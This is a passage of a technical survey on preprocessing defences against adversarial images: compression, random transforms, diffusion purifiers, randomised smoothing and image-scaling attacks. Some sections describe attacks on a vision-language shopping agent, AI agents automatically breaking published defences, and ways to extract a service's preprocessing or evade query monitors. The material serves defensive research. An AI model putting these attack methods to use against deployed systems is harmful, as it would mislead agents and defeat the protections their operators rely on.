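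Lin and colleagues gave even the attacker who did not know the defence eight perturbations for each page, five of them low-frequency and three designed to survive random compression, rescaling, noise and blur. They scored each defence against whichever did the most damage. The informed attacker started from that perturbation and took 60 more steps through the defence, using BPDA for JPEG and averaging over two draws for random noise. The table shows how often the agent chose correctly on 60 pages, with 95% intervals.

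| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware of the defence | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7) | 8.3% (1.7 to 16.7) |
| Random noise, spread of 16/255 | 39.6% (28.3 to 51.3) | 12.1% (5.0 to 20.0) |

Sixty pages is a small sample, but the intervals for the two attackers don't overlap. Part of each drop may come from the attack's extra steps rather than from the attacker knowing the defence, since Lin and colleagues don't report an attack with as many steps on the undefended agent. Either way, the agent made few correct choices. Purifiers based on generative models did considerably better in the same test.

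Lin and colleagues also cite PRAC, an earlier attack on Qwen3-VL that was limited to much smaller changes to the image. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut its success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, and designing the perturbation to survive JPEG raised it back to 53.3%. The recovery was partial either because compression still made the attack harder or because the adapted attack was not as strong as it could have been.

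### AI agents that write the attacks

Adapting an attack used to require an expert to read the defence's code and find where it interferes with the gradient. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this work. It contains 51 implementations of published defences, either the original research code or other people's versions of it, and 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. The agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that fool the defended classifier. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its clean accuracy.

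In the first version, from March 2025, Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps that a human attacker would also follow. The best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the table shows the number of research defences, out of 51, for which it completed each step.

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence and the network as a single function | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
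| Fool it with one step of FGSM | 13 |
| Fool it with many steps of PGD | 11 |

Most of the agents' failures came before the attack. Many defences alter the image with ordinary program code that the agents could not convert into a form that gives gradients. When the conversion succeeded but the function was still not differentiable, the cause was almost always a component with no obvious smooth replacement. The agents also broke none of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't contain. These failures were due more to the difficulty of working with messy code than to the strength of the defences.

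In the July 2025 conference version, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the simplified ones. The best combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Carlini and colleagues note that they may have used some defences with poor settings, so breaking a defence in the benchmark does not prove that the original is broken. Models have improved a lot since then, so current agents can probably break more.

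Even in early 2025, an agent's attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Designers can also use such agents to attack their own defences before publishing them. Carlini had already given GPT-4 a standard checklist and screenshots of the SABRE paper, and it correctly identified the 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 as impossible. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have devised new attacks that beat existing methods against defended language models, and argues that every evaluation of a defence should include such automated attacks.

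### How secret can a filter stay?

A real attacker may not know which filter a defence uses, but Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing test should at least let the attacker submit queries and know the network's design and training method. They accept that other parts of a defence can be secret, such as the weights or the random choices made for each image. They also acknowledge that quilting, which depends on a private collection of image patches, may be stronger against an attacker who lacks full details of the process.

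A standard filter has few settings for an attacker to guess. JPEG quality is usually a number from 1 to 100, so keeping it secret adds less than seven bits of uncertainty, and most services probably use one of a few common values. A Gaussian blur has little to set besides its width. In *GraCIAS*, Shukla, Turaga and Anand (2020) give this as a reason to prefer filters with random weights, which they argue are harder for an attacker to approximate.

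An attacker who can't submit queries can still prepare for a range of filters. Lin and colleagues tested this on 126 photographs containing text, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Without a defence, the model's accuracy under attack was 22.8%. JPEG compression at quality 20 raised it to 66.9% (58.7 to 74.9) when the attacker had prepared only for qualities between 60 and 95. When they added a perturbation prepared for qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 57.1% (48.7 to 65.6). Quality 20 therefore gave substantial protection when the attacker didn't expect it, and preparing for it removed only part of the benefit. At quality 50, which is closer to what an attacker would expect, accuracy was only about 47% whichever range the attacker had prepared for. Harsh compression also reduced accuracy when there was no attack, by 5.5 percentage points at quality 20 on the shop pages.

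Secrecy also hinders attackers who can submit queries. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that a single preprocessing step made the best label-only attacks up to seven times less effective. This happens because preprocessing can turn many different images into the same network input. Suppose a service shrinks a 1,024 × 1,024 upload to 224 × 224 by picking individual pixels. It ignores 95% of the pixels, so an attacker who doesn't know this puts most of the perturbation in pixels that never reach the network.

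However, the answers to queries can reveal the preprocessing. An attacker can find an image so close to a decision boundary that almost any change flips its label, then compress it at quality 75 and submit it again. If the service already compresses every upload at quality 75, the second compression makes almost no difference and the label should stay the same. If the service uses different preprocessing, the label is more likely to flip. Repeating this with several images and settings narrows down which preprocessing the service uses. Sitawarin and colleagues developed an attack that extracts a service's preprocessing steps in roughly this way. The extraction takes a few hundred queries, after which an attack adapted to those steps is nearly as effective as one on the network without preprocessing.

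The test takes only a few hundred queries, while the label-only attacks on ImageNet described above needed a thousand or more per image. The attacker also needs to run it only once per service, because the same filter processes every image. The defender could change the filter regularly, but each change might require retraining the classifier to keep its accuracy, and the attacker could repeat the test.

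The same problem affects resizing, which nearly every service performs. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes a label-only attack that accounts for resizing, and reports that most defences for this step fail when the attacker targets the resizing and the network together.

Query attacks have a practical weakness because the service can see the queries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) assumes that security systems log their users' queries and can slow down or cut off anyone who looks suspicious. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposes keeping a history of past queries and looking for sequences that resemble the construction of an adversarial example. It also introduces "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to get past such detectors. Monitoring queries would hinder an attacker whether or not the service filters images, but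 it doesn't protect against perturbations prepared on a public copy of the model.

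## Random transformations and generative purifiers

A blur or a JPEG setting does the same thing to every image, so an attacker can identify it and account for it. Some defences try to prevent this by choosing a new random transformation for each image. Others use a generative model to redraw the image before classification. Both make attacks slower and harder to get right, but better attacks have removed much of the robustness originally reported for these defences.

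### Averaging over random draws

The attacker's answer to random choices is to average over many draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. If the defence draws a transformation $t$ from a set $T$, the attacker follows

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big] \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y)$$

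Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attacker draws $n$ new transformations at each PGD step, computes the gradient through each one and moves along the mean. Averaging shrinks the part of the gradient that varies randomly between draws in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If that part is three times as large as the shared part on a single draw, averaging 36 draws reduces it to half the size of the shared part.

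The runner-up in the 2017 competition resized and padded each image at random, choosing from 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its designers tried an attack on a small, fixed selection of these combinations, which left an Inception-v3 network with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on a much larger selection as computationally impossible.

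Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had overfitted to the fixed selection. They reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% using EOT with perturbations of at most 8/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. The attacker did not need to try all 12,528 combinations, because a perturbation that works on a large enough sample usually works on the rest.

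The need to classify ordinary images accurately limits the protection this kind of randomness can give. The network has to give the same answer whichever transformation the defence draws, so designers choose mild transformations or train the network on transformed images. But a perturbation will then often affect the network in much the same way under every draw. Stronger transformations would make the draws differ more, but they would also cause more errors on ordinary images.

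### Many random transformations at once

In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms, or BaRT, which applies a random selection of transformations in random order. The selection can include noise, blur, JPEG compression, colour changes and cropping. They reported robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defences.

Their attack used BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation and supply its gradient. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette and compared this attack with others. Each attack took 40 steps at a budget of 16/255.

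| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy, nearly all BaRT transformations | Accuracy, differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, otherwise imitation | 25.2% | – |
| Exact | – | 26.1% |

Using the imitation networks worked worse than assuming that the transformations changed nothing. Each of the networks' output pixels could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so they couldn't imitate a crop, which moves pixels much farther. The attack also multiplies the gradients of several transformations, so one bad imitation can spoil the result.

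Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this type that they could. They chose from 33 differentiable transformations and used an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly to apply them. The defence kept 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette under an ordinary EOT attack, but only 6.3% under a stronger one.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
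| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Ordinary EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Improved attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

The improved attack makes three changes to use noisy gradients more effectively. It averages the network's scores over the draws and then widens the gap between the highest wrong score and the right one, a gap that varies less between draws than the usual loss. It gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections. It also uses momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps. Momentum alone reduced Imagenette accuracy to 23%, while the other two changes without momentum reduced it to 51%.

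AutoAttack did badly because it usually stops as soon as it finds one misclassification. Against a random defence, that misclassification may be due to chance, and the network may classify the same image correctly the next time.

Adding adversarial training to the random transformations raised accuracy under the improved attack from 29.9% to 41.3% on CIFAR-10, but only from 6.3% to 8.7% on Imagenette. Two standard adversarially trained networks without random transformations did better, with 45% to 47% on CIFAR-10 and 33% to 37% on Imagenette. The attack used in training took 50 steps, whereas the improved attack needed more than 1,000 before accuracy levelled off, so the network learned from weak examples. Random transformations alone did give some protection on CIFAR-10, since an ordinary network scored 0%. The perturbation budget for Imagenette was four times the usual ImageNet budget,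 so those results don't rule out a benefit against smaller perturbations.

### Classifying several resolutions together

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines randomness with blurring while keeping the fine detail. The method shrinks a CIFAR-10 image to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, enlarges these copies, and stacks them with the full-size image to make one input with 12 colour channels. Each copy also gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels and small changes in contrast and colour. A perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel largely vanishes from the coarser copies, so an attacker must also make broad changes to alter all four versions.

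The classifier also makes a separate prediction from each of several internal layers, because an attack that fools the final layer often affects earlier ones less. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by rescaling the scores and taking roughly the third-highest for each class, so a single badly fooled layer can't determine the result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that, without adversarial training, their models reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. These results were similar to or better than those of the best adversarially trained networks of the time. Light adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%. Attacks that started from a blank image also produced recognisable pictures of the target class, as earlier work had observed in robust networks.

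Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack was strong enough to test this design. They changed the network's last layer so that every test image had a misclassified image within the budget, but the original attack found one in only 60% of cases. They then trained the defence with its public code and strengthened the attack in stages, using 100 test images from each data set.

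| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a copy of the network that averages the layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax, then giving the resulting images to the real defence. With CrossMax, a small change to the image can alter which layer supplies the third-highest score, so the gradient keeps changing direction. This gradient masking comes from the step after the network rather than the one before it. Averaging over the random noise removed a second obstacle to the attack.

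This defence's gradients produce meaningful pictures, yet the network is only slightly robust, so recognisable attack images are not good evidence of robustness. In an earlier version, Zhang and colleagues mistakenly allowed perturbations up to ten times the budget. Fort discovered the error, and the results in the table come from the corrected attack. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the larger or adversarially trained versions behind the highest reported scores, because their code and models were not public.

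### Redrawing the image

A purifier tries to replace the attacked image with a similar one that looks natural. PixelDefend, an early purifier, searches near the input for an image to which its generative model assigns a higher probability. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with an ordinary classifier, and thought it would be impractical to attack through the whole search. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating the search and reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness.

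Another early purifier, Defense-GAN, replaces a handwritten digit with the closest one that its generator can produce. But Athalye and colleagues found that the generator can produce digits that the classifier mislabels, and a perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these unchanged. The actual version was harder to attack because its search often missed the closest digit, and their attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

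Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, the type behind many image generators. DiffPure, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), works in three stages:

1. Mix the image with random noise $n$: $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,n$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises.
2. Use a network trained on natural images to estimate the noise, remove a little of it, and repeat until no noise is left.
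3. Give the result to the classifier.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that adding too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while adding too much destroys the content of the picture.

Random noise has the same average energy at every frequency, so it can hide parts of a perturbation that a low-pass filter would let through. Suppose the noise typically changes each value by 64/255, and an attacker changes each value by 4/255 in a pattern with a flat spectrum. The perturbation is about one sixteenth the size of the noise at every frequency, so the denoising network can't detect it from any single frequency.

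The comparison changes if the attacker concentrates the perturbation. A uniform shift of 4/255 across one colour channel of a 224 × 224 image puts all its energy into a single coefficient, which is 224 times as large as it would be with a flat spectrum and 14 times as large as the noise. If the same energy were split evenly among a hundred low-frequency waves, each wave would still be 1.4 times as large as the noise. Noise therefore masks a perturbation spread over the whole spectrum, but not necessarily one made of a few broad waves.

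The denoising stage doesn't solve this problem either. The best linear denoiser multiplies each coefficient by $S/(S+\sigma^2)$, where $S$ is the typical energy of photographs at that frequency and $\sigma^2$ is the energy of the noise. This factor is near 1 at low frequencies and near 0 at high ones, so adding noise and denoising linearly amounts to a low-pass filter with some noise left over. A diffusion model is nonlinear and can do better, but it also tends to keep whatever looks like part of a photograph, including smooth changes in shading.

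### Attacks through a diffusion purifier

DiffPure did much better than earlier purifiers in its designers' tests, which included AutoAttack and BPDA with EOT. Later work questioned whether such tests were strong enough. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles for the attacker: gradients that vanish or explode over many denoising steps, the memory needed to store those steps, and the random noise. An attacker can save memory by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the others. *ADBM* (2024) combines this with full gradients, many steps and many noise draws, and concludes that the earlier tests of DiffPure were insufficient.

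*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes attacks in which the attacker knows the purifier's random choices. Purifiers showed little ability to remove adversarial perturbations against these attacks. Most of their robustness came from randomness that made the best direction of attack hard to predict, much as in the random-transformation defences.

DiffBreak, a 2025 attack by Kassis and colleagues, uses low-frequency perturbations, which the calculation above suggests should survive purification. *TARO* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, with 20 noise draws per step, DiffBreak reduced both a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser to 0.0% accuracy. These results aren't directly comparable with those at 8/255, because DiffBreak limits a measure of visual similarity instead of the change to each pixel. A newer purifier proposed in the same paper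 remained substantially more robust.

Purifiers can also fail against attacks that don't add a small pattern to the image. In *NAPPure*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked a road-sign classifier by blurring, partly covering or warping the pictures. Average accuracy under attack was 43.2% with standard purification and 33.8% with adversarial training. It was 70.8% with their purifier, which estimates the original picture together with the blur, patch or warp. However, this method requires knowing the type of change in advance.

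### One perturbation against many purifiers

An attacker doesn't need to know which purifier is in use. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues made perturbations by attacking a classifier through one diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then tested them on eight other filters and purifiers. They used 40 PGD steps, five noise draws per step and a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet-style photographs. The classifier was always the same ordinary ResNet-50, and the attacker had its weights.

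The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The middle column is for PGD on the classifier alone, without accounting for preprocessing.

| Preprocessing | Clean accuracy | PGD on the classifier | Attack through the cheap purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |
| 5 × 5 average | 87.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 89.4% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 95.2% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
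| ContrastDiff | 95.4% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI | 97.8% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The last three rows are diffusion purifiers. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, they worked very well and changed fewer correct predictions than the simple filters. The attack that used the low-compute purifier still succeeded an average of 79.5% of the time across the eight defences. It took 2.3 minutes per image and never used the target purifier's gradients or outputs.

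The attack's success depends on the choice of stand-in. Perturbations made through a 5 × 5 averaging filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak filter leaves many parts of the image open to attack, and a stronger purifier then suppresses the changes there. Using the identity to approximate the low-compute purifier's gradient also worked poorly, succeeding against DiffPure 15.8% of the time, because diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images.

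Perturbations made without a purifier in mind fare much worse, as attempts to protect pictures from AI editing show. Some owners add adversarial perturbations to their pictures before publishing them, so that editing models give bad results. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six such methods on 2,100 editing tasks. Redrawing the protected pictures with a different kind of generative model largely erased the protection, cutting the average squared difference between their edits and edits of the unprotected originals by roughly half to three quarters. These owners must choose a perturbation before knowing which purifier will be used, whereas someone attacking a public classifier can design the perturbation around the classifier's purifier.

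### Purifiers on full-size web pages

The best recent results for purifiers come from tests on the shopping agent described in the previous section. Lin and colleagues measured the agent's accuracy with several purifiers under the same attacks. The informed attacker computed gradients through every denoising step.

Divide-and-Conquer is a diffusion purifier that adds more noise to the parts of the page the agent's model attends to. A variant with extra noise raises the noise level on the rest of the page. The "uniform noise" purifier uses the same level across the whole page. SSNI estimates a suitable level for each image, and DiffCAP stops adding noise when the image's features become stable.

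| Purifier | Accuracy lost on unaltered pages | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker | Seconds per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% | 1.05 |
| The same, with extra noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% | not given |
| Uniform noise, 2 steps | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% | not given |
| SSNI | 2.5 points | 45.0% | 30.0% | 12.35 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 point | 25.0% | 10.0% | 0.57 |

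The attack results in the first three rows come from 60 pages, and those for SSNI and DiffCAP come from only 20. JPEG at quality 60 and four-step Divide-and-Conquer both lost 3.0 points on unaltered pages, but JPEG's accuracy against the informed attacker was only 8.3%. On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Divide-and-Conquer again did far better than JPEG and other simple transformations against an unaware attacker.

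The amount of noise mattered more than its placement. Divide-and-Conquer did about as well with the noise map switched off. With uniform noise, accuracy against the unaware attacker was 51.7% at a tenth of the full diffusion schedule, 85.0% at a fifth and 88.3% at three tenths. At four tenths it fell to 81.7%, and the purifier lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 15.5 points. SSNI added too little noise because its estimate barely responded to low-frequency perturbations, rising by only about 1% when Lin and colleagues added one to a photograph.

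Many diffusion models accept only 256 × 256 pixels, while the shop pages measured 960 × 540. Shrinking the input to fit, which is itself a form of low-pass filtering, lowered scores by 16.5 points on unaltered shop pages and by 35.7 points on photographs paired with questions about the text in them. Purifying overlapping tiles at full size reduced these losses to 3.0 and 4.0 points.

A major remaining drawback is that purification is slow. The agent combined four draws per shop page. On a high-end NVIDIA H100 processor, this takes about 4 seconds with four-step Divide-and-Conquer and about 3 minutes with the original 200-step version. Limiting the loss on text to 4.0 points required a vote over 20 draws, which takes about 28 seconds per photograph. A blur or JPEG compression takes a tiny fraction of a second.

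The figures for the informed attacker are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. The main attack took 60 steps, whereas the improved attack on random transformations needed more than 1,000 to level off. When Lin and colleagues extended the main attack to 180 steps and added a restart on 20 pages, accuracy with uniform noise fell from 95% to 80%, though Divide-and-Conquer lost only 2.5 points. In another check on ten pages, raising the budget from 8/255 to 24/255 didn't lower Divide-and-Conquer's accuracy. That is one of the signs of gradient masking, but the test was so small that a single page counts for ten points.

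## Preprocessing whose protection can be proved or derived

Accuracy under attack can fall whenever someone finds a better attack, as it did for most of the preprocessing defences above. Two kinds of preprocessing have a stronger argument behind them. If a defence adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote, a theorem gives a distance within which no perturbation can change the winning class. If a program averages pixels properly before shrinking an image, an attacker can't hide a different picture in the pixels that the program would otherwise have skipped.

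### Why small perturbations can't change the vote

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$. It adds fresh random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy with $f$, and returns the most common class:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\eta$ follows a bell curve, and $\sigma$ is its typical size per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose $f$ gives the winning class to at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

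$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner. The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. $R$ is the certified radius.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes. It is one whose decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift, so that the cloud moves straight towards it. Only the noise along that one direction then matters, and the winner's share becomes

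$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < R$. Any other classifier with the same $p$ keeps at least as many votes.

For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.9, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. A perturbation of size 0.3 leaves the winner's share at 75% or more, and the share can fall to 50% only when the size reaches 0.64. Nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about $f$, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond this one.

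The proof holds however the attacker chooses the perturbation, with or without gradients, and even if the attacker knows the weights, the noise level and the rest of the procedure. However, the defence must draw the noise after the attacker has chosen the perturbation, because an attacker who knew the draws in advance could design the perturbation around them.

### How small the certified radius is

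A change of 4/255 to every value of a 224 × 224 colour image has an ℓ2 size of 6.1, more than nine times the radius in the example. A perturbation of size 0.64 changes each value by only 0.42/255 if it is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, but it can change each by about 16/255 if the attacker concentrates it on 100 of them.

The noise itself is far larger than the perturbations it protects against, with an ℓ2 size of about 194. It can be this large because it points in a random direction, so its component along any particular perturbation is typically only 0.5.

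Larger images don't close the gap. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger image can tolerate more noise before its content disappears, so the certified radius can grow with resolution. If an image becomes four times as wide and tall, averaging neighbouring pixels can offset about four times as much noise, but a change of 4/255 to every value also becomes four times as large in ℓ2.

### Estimating the vote

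No one can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify a much larger set of new copies, such as 100,000, and count how many fall in that class.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound on $p$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

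The number of copies limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound on $p$ is 0.9993 and the radius is $3.2\sigma$. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to $3.8\sigma$. Certifying a radius of 6.1 with $\sigma$ at 1 would take more than ten billion copies, even if the classifier never made a mistake.

Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. A service that needs only the predicted class can use fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system gave no answer for 12% of unaltered images. An attacker can also push the vote close to a tie while staying within the certified radius, so that the system gives no answer more often.

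### What the denoiser adds

An ordinary network does badly on images with this much noise, so few of its votes go to the correct class. Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a trained denoiser in front of it. Each noisy copy goes through the denoiser and then the classifier, and the votes are counted as before.

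With an ordinary ResNet-50, this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and certifies to at least the stated radius. A denoiser trained using similar networks, without access to the classifier's weights, still achieved 31%.

The guarantee comes from the noise and the vote, so the denoiser does not have to remove the attack. In the theorem, $f$ is the denoiser and classifier together, and the result would hold for any denoiser. A denoiser that turned every image into the same grey square would make the vote impossible to change, but the answer would nearly always be wrong. A good denoiser removes the added noise, so more copies get the correct label and $p$ rises.

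Salman and colleagues found that a denoiser trained to preserve the classifier's label produced more certified images than the one that restored pixels most accurately, though it left strange artefacts in the pictures. They also applied the method to four commercial image-recognition services, including Google Cloud Vision, without access to the underlying models. On 100 test images, the denoisers raised certified accuracy for all four, but each image required 100 queries.

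Diffusion models, covered in the previous section as purifiers without a proof, also make good denoisers here. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier without training either further. They ran the diffusion model for a single step, which gave blurry but mostly faithful pictures. The usual many steps gave sharper pictures with invented details, and the classifier recognised fewer of them. A different many-step method, which adds no new noise along the way, later did better than the single step on CIFAR-10 but ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

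### Certified accuracy today

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, using the best noise level tested for each radius.

| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues, 2020 | 33% | 14% | not given | not given |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

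The 2025 figures come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), which trained the classifier on the noisy images that the denoiser handled worst. It tested only 100 images, so each figure could easily be off by several points. On the same task, the 2022 method with a classifier trained on denoised images reached 68%, 59%, 39% and 22%.

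*DensePure* (2022) denoises each noisy copy several times with different random choices and takes a vote over the results. A comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) gives its certified accuracy as 67.0% at a radius of 1.0 and 42.2% at 2.0, slightly above the 2025 figures. The best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 is therefore about two thirds, and that radius is one sixth of the usual ImageNet budget measured in ℓ2.

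On CIFAR-10, the certificates reach the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues trained their classifier on denoised images and certified 65.5% of test images at that radius, while classifying 91.2% of unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 1.0, they certified 35.5%, which Hedayatnia and colleagues later raised to 46.6%.

These figures are lower bounds on robustness. An image without a certificate at some radius may still resist every attack of that size, whereas the AutoAttack figures for adversarially trained networks could fall if someone found a better attack, so the two aren't directly comparable. Smoothing currently gives no useful guarantee to a defender who needs to withstand changes of 4/255 per value on ImageNet.

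More noise allows a larger radius but makes classification harder. In the 2022 tests on ImageNet, noise of 0.25 gave 82.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 71.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With 10,000 copies, the largest radius that this noise level can certify is 3.2 × 0.25, or 0.8, so no image could be certified at 1.0. With noise of 1.0, some images could be certified at a radius of 3.0, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 60.0%.

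Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose a noise level for each image. An attacker might change the image just enough to change the chosen level, so they use a second smoothed classifier to choose the level and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. The method improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 but required about 60% more computation.

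The main practical drawback is still the number of runs. The 2022 and 2025 methods both ran 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture through the diffusion model and the classifier. For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which at their reported speed takes about two minutes per image on a data-centre processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying images nearly ten times as fast by using a linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of the noise.

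*LipNeXt* (2026), which seeks certificates that don't rely on sampling, also objects that smoothing can wrongly certify an image by chance. Usual settings keep that risk below 0.1%. This seems minor compared with the computation smoothing requires and the small radius it certifies, since the best smoothed ImageNet classifiers misclassify about a fifth of unaltered images.

### Pictures that change when shrunk

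A certificate covers the image to which the defense adds noise, which is usually the version already shrunk to fit the network. An attacker who controls the original upload may be able to change that smaller version completely. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that shrinking it produces a photograph of a dog. Even a perfectly robust classifier would then label the image "dog".

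Researchers published the attack in 2019, and Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained why it works. To shrink a picture, a program places a small window at regular intervals and combines the pixels inside it. If the intervals are wider than the window, it skips the pixels in between. With a shrink factor of $s$ and a window $k$ pixels wide, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most

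$$\left(\frac{k}{s}\right)^2$$

Suppose a program shrinks a picture from 2,240 × 2,240 pixels to 224 × 224, so $s$ is 10. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour, copies one pixel from each 10 × 10 block and discards the other 99. Bilinear scaling with a fixed window of two pixels uses at most 4% of the picture. An attacker can exploit the resulting aliasing by writing the dog into the pixels that are used and leaving the rest of the cat unchanged. At full size, the altered pixels look like faint, regularly spaced dots.

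The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the target size, but not the network. Queries can reveal both, as they can for other preprocessing. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the same attack can hide tampered examples in training data, since someone checking the full-size images won't see the scaled versions the network learns from.

### Why averaging exposes the hidden picture

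The remedy is a low-pass filter whose width grows with the shrink factor. The simplest version, area scaling, replaces each block of pixels with its average, so every pixel counts equally.

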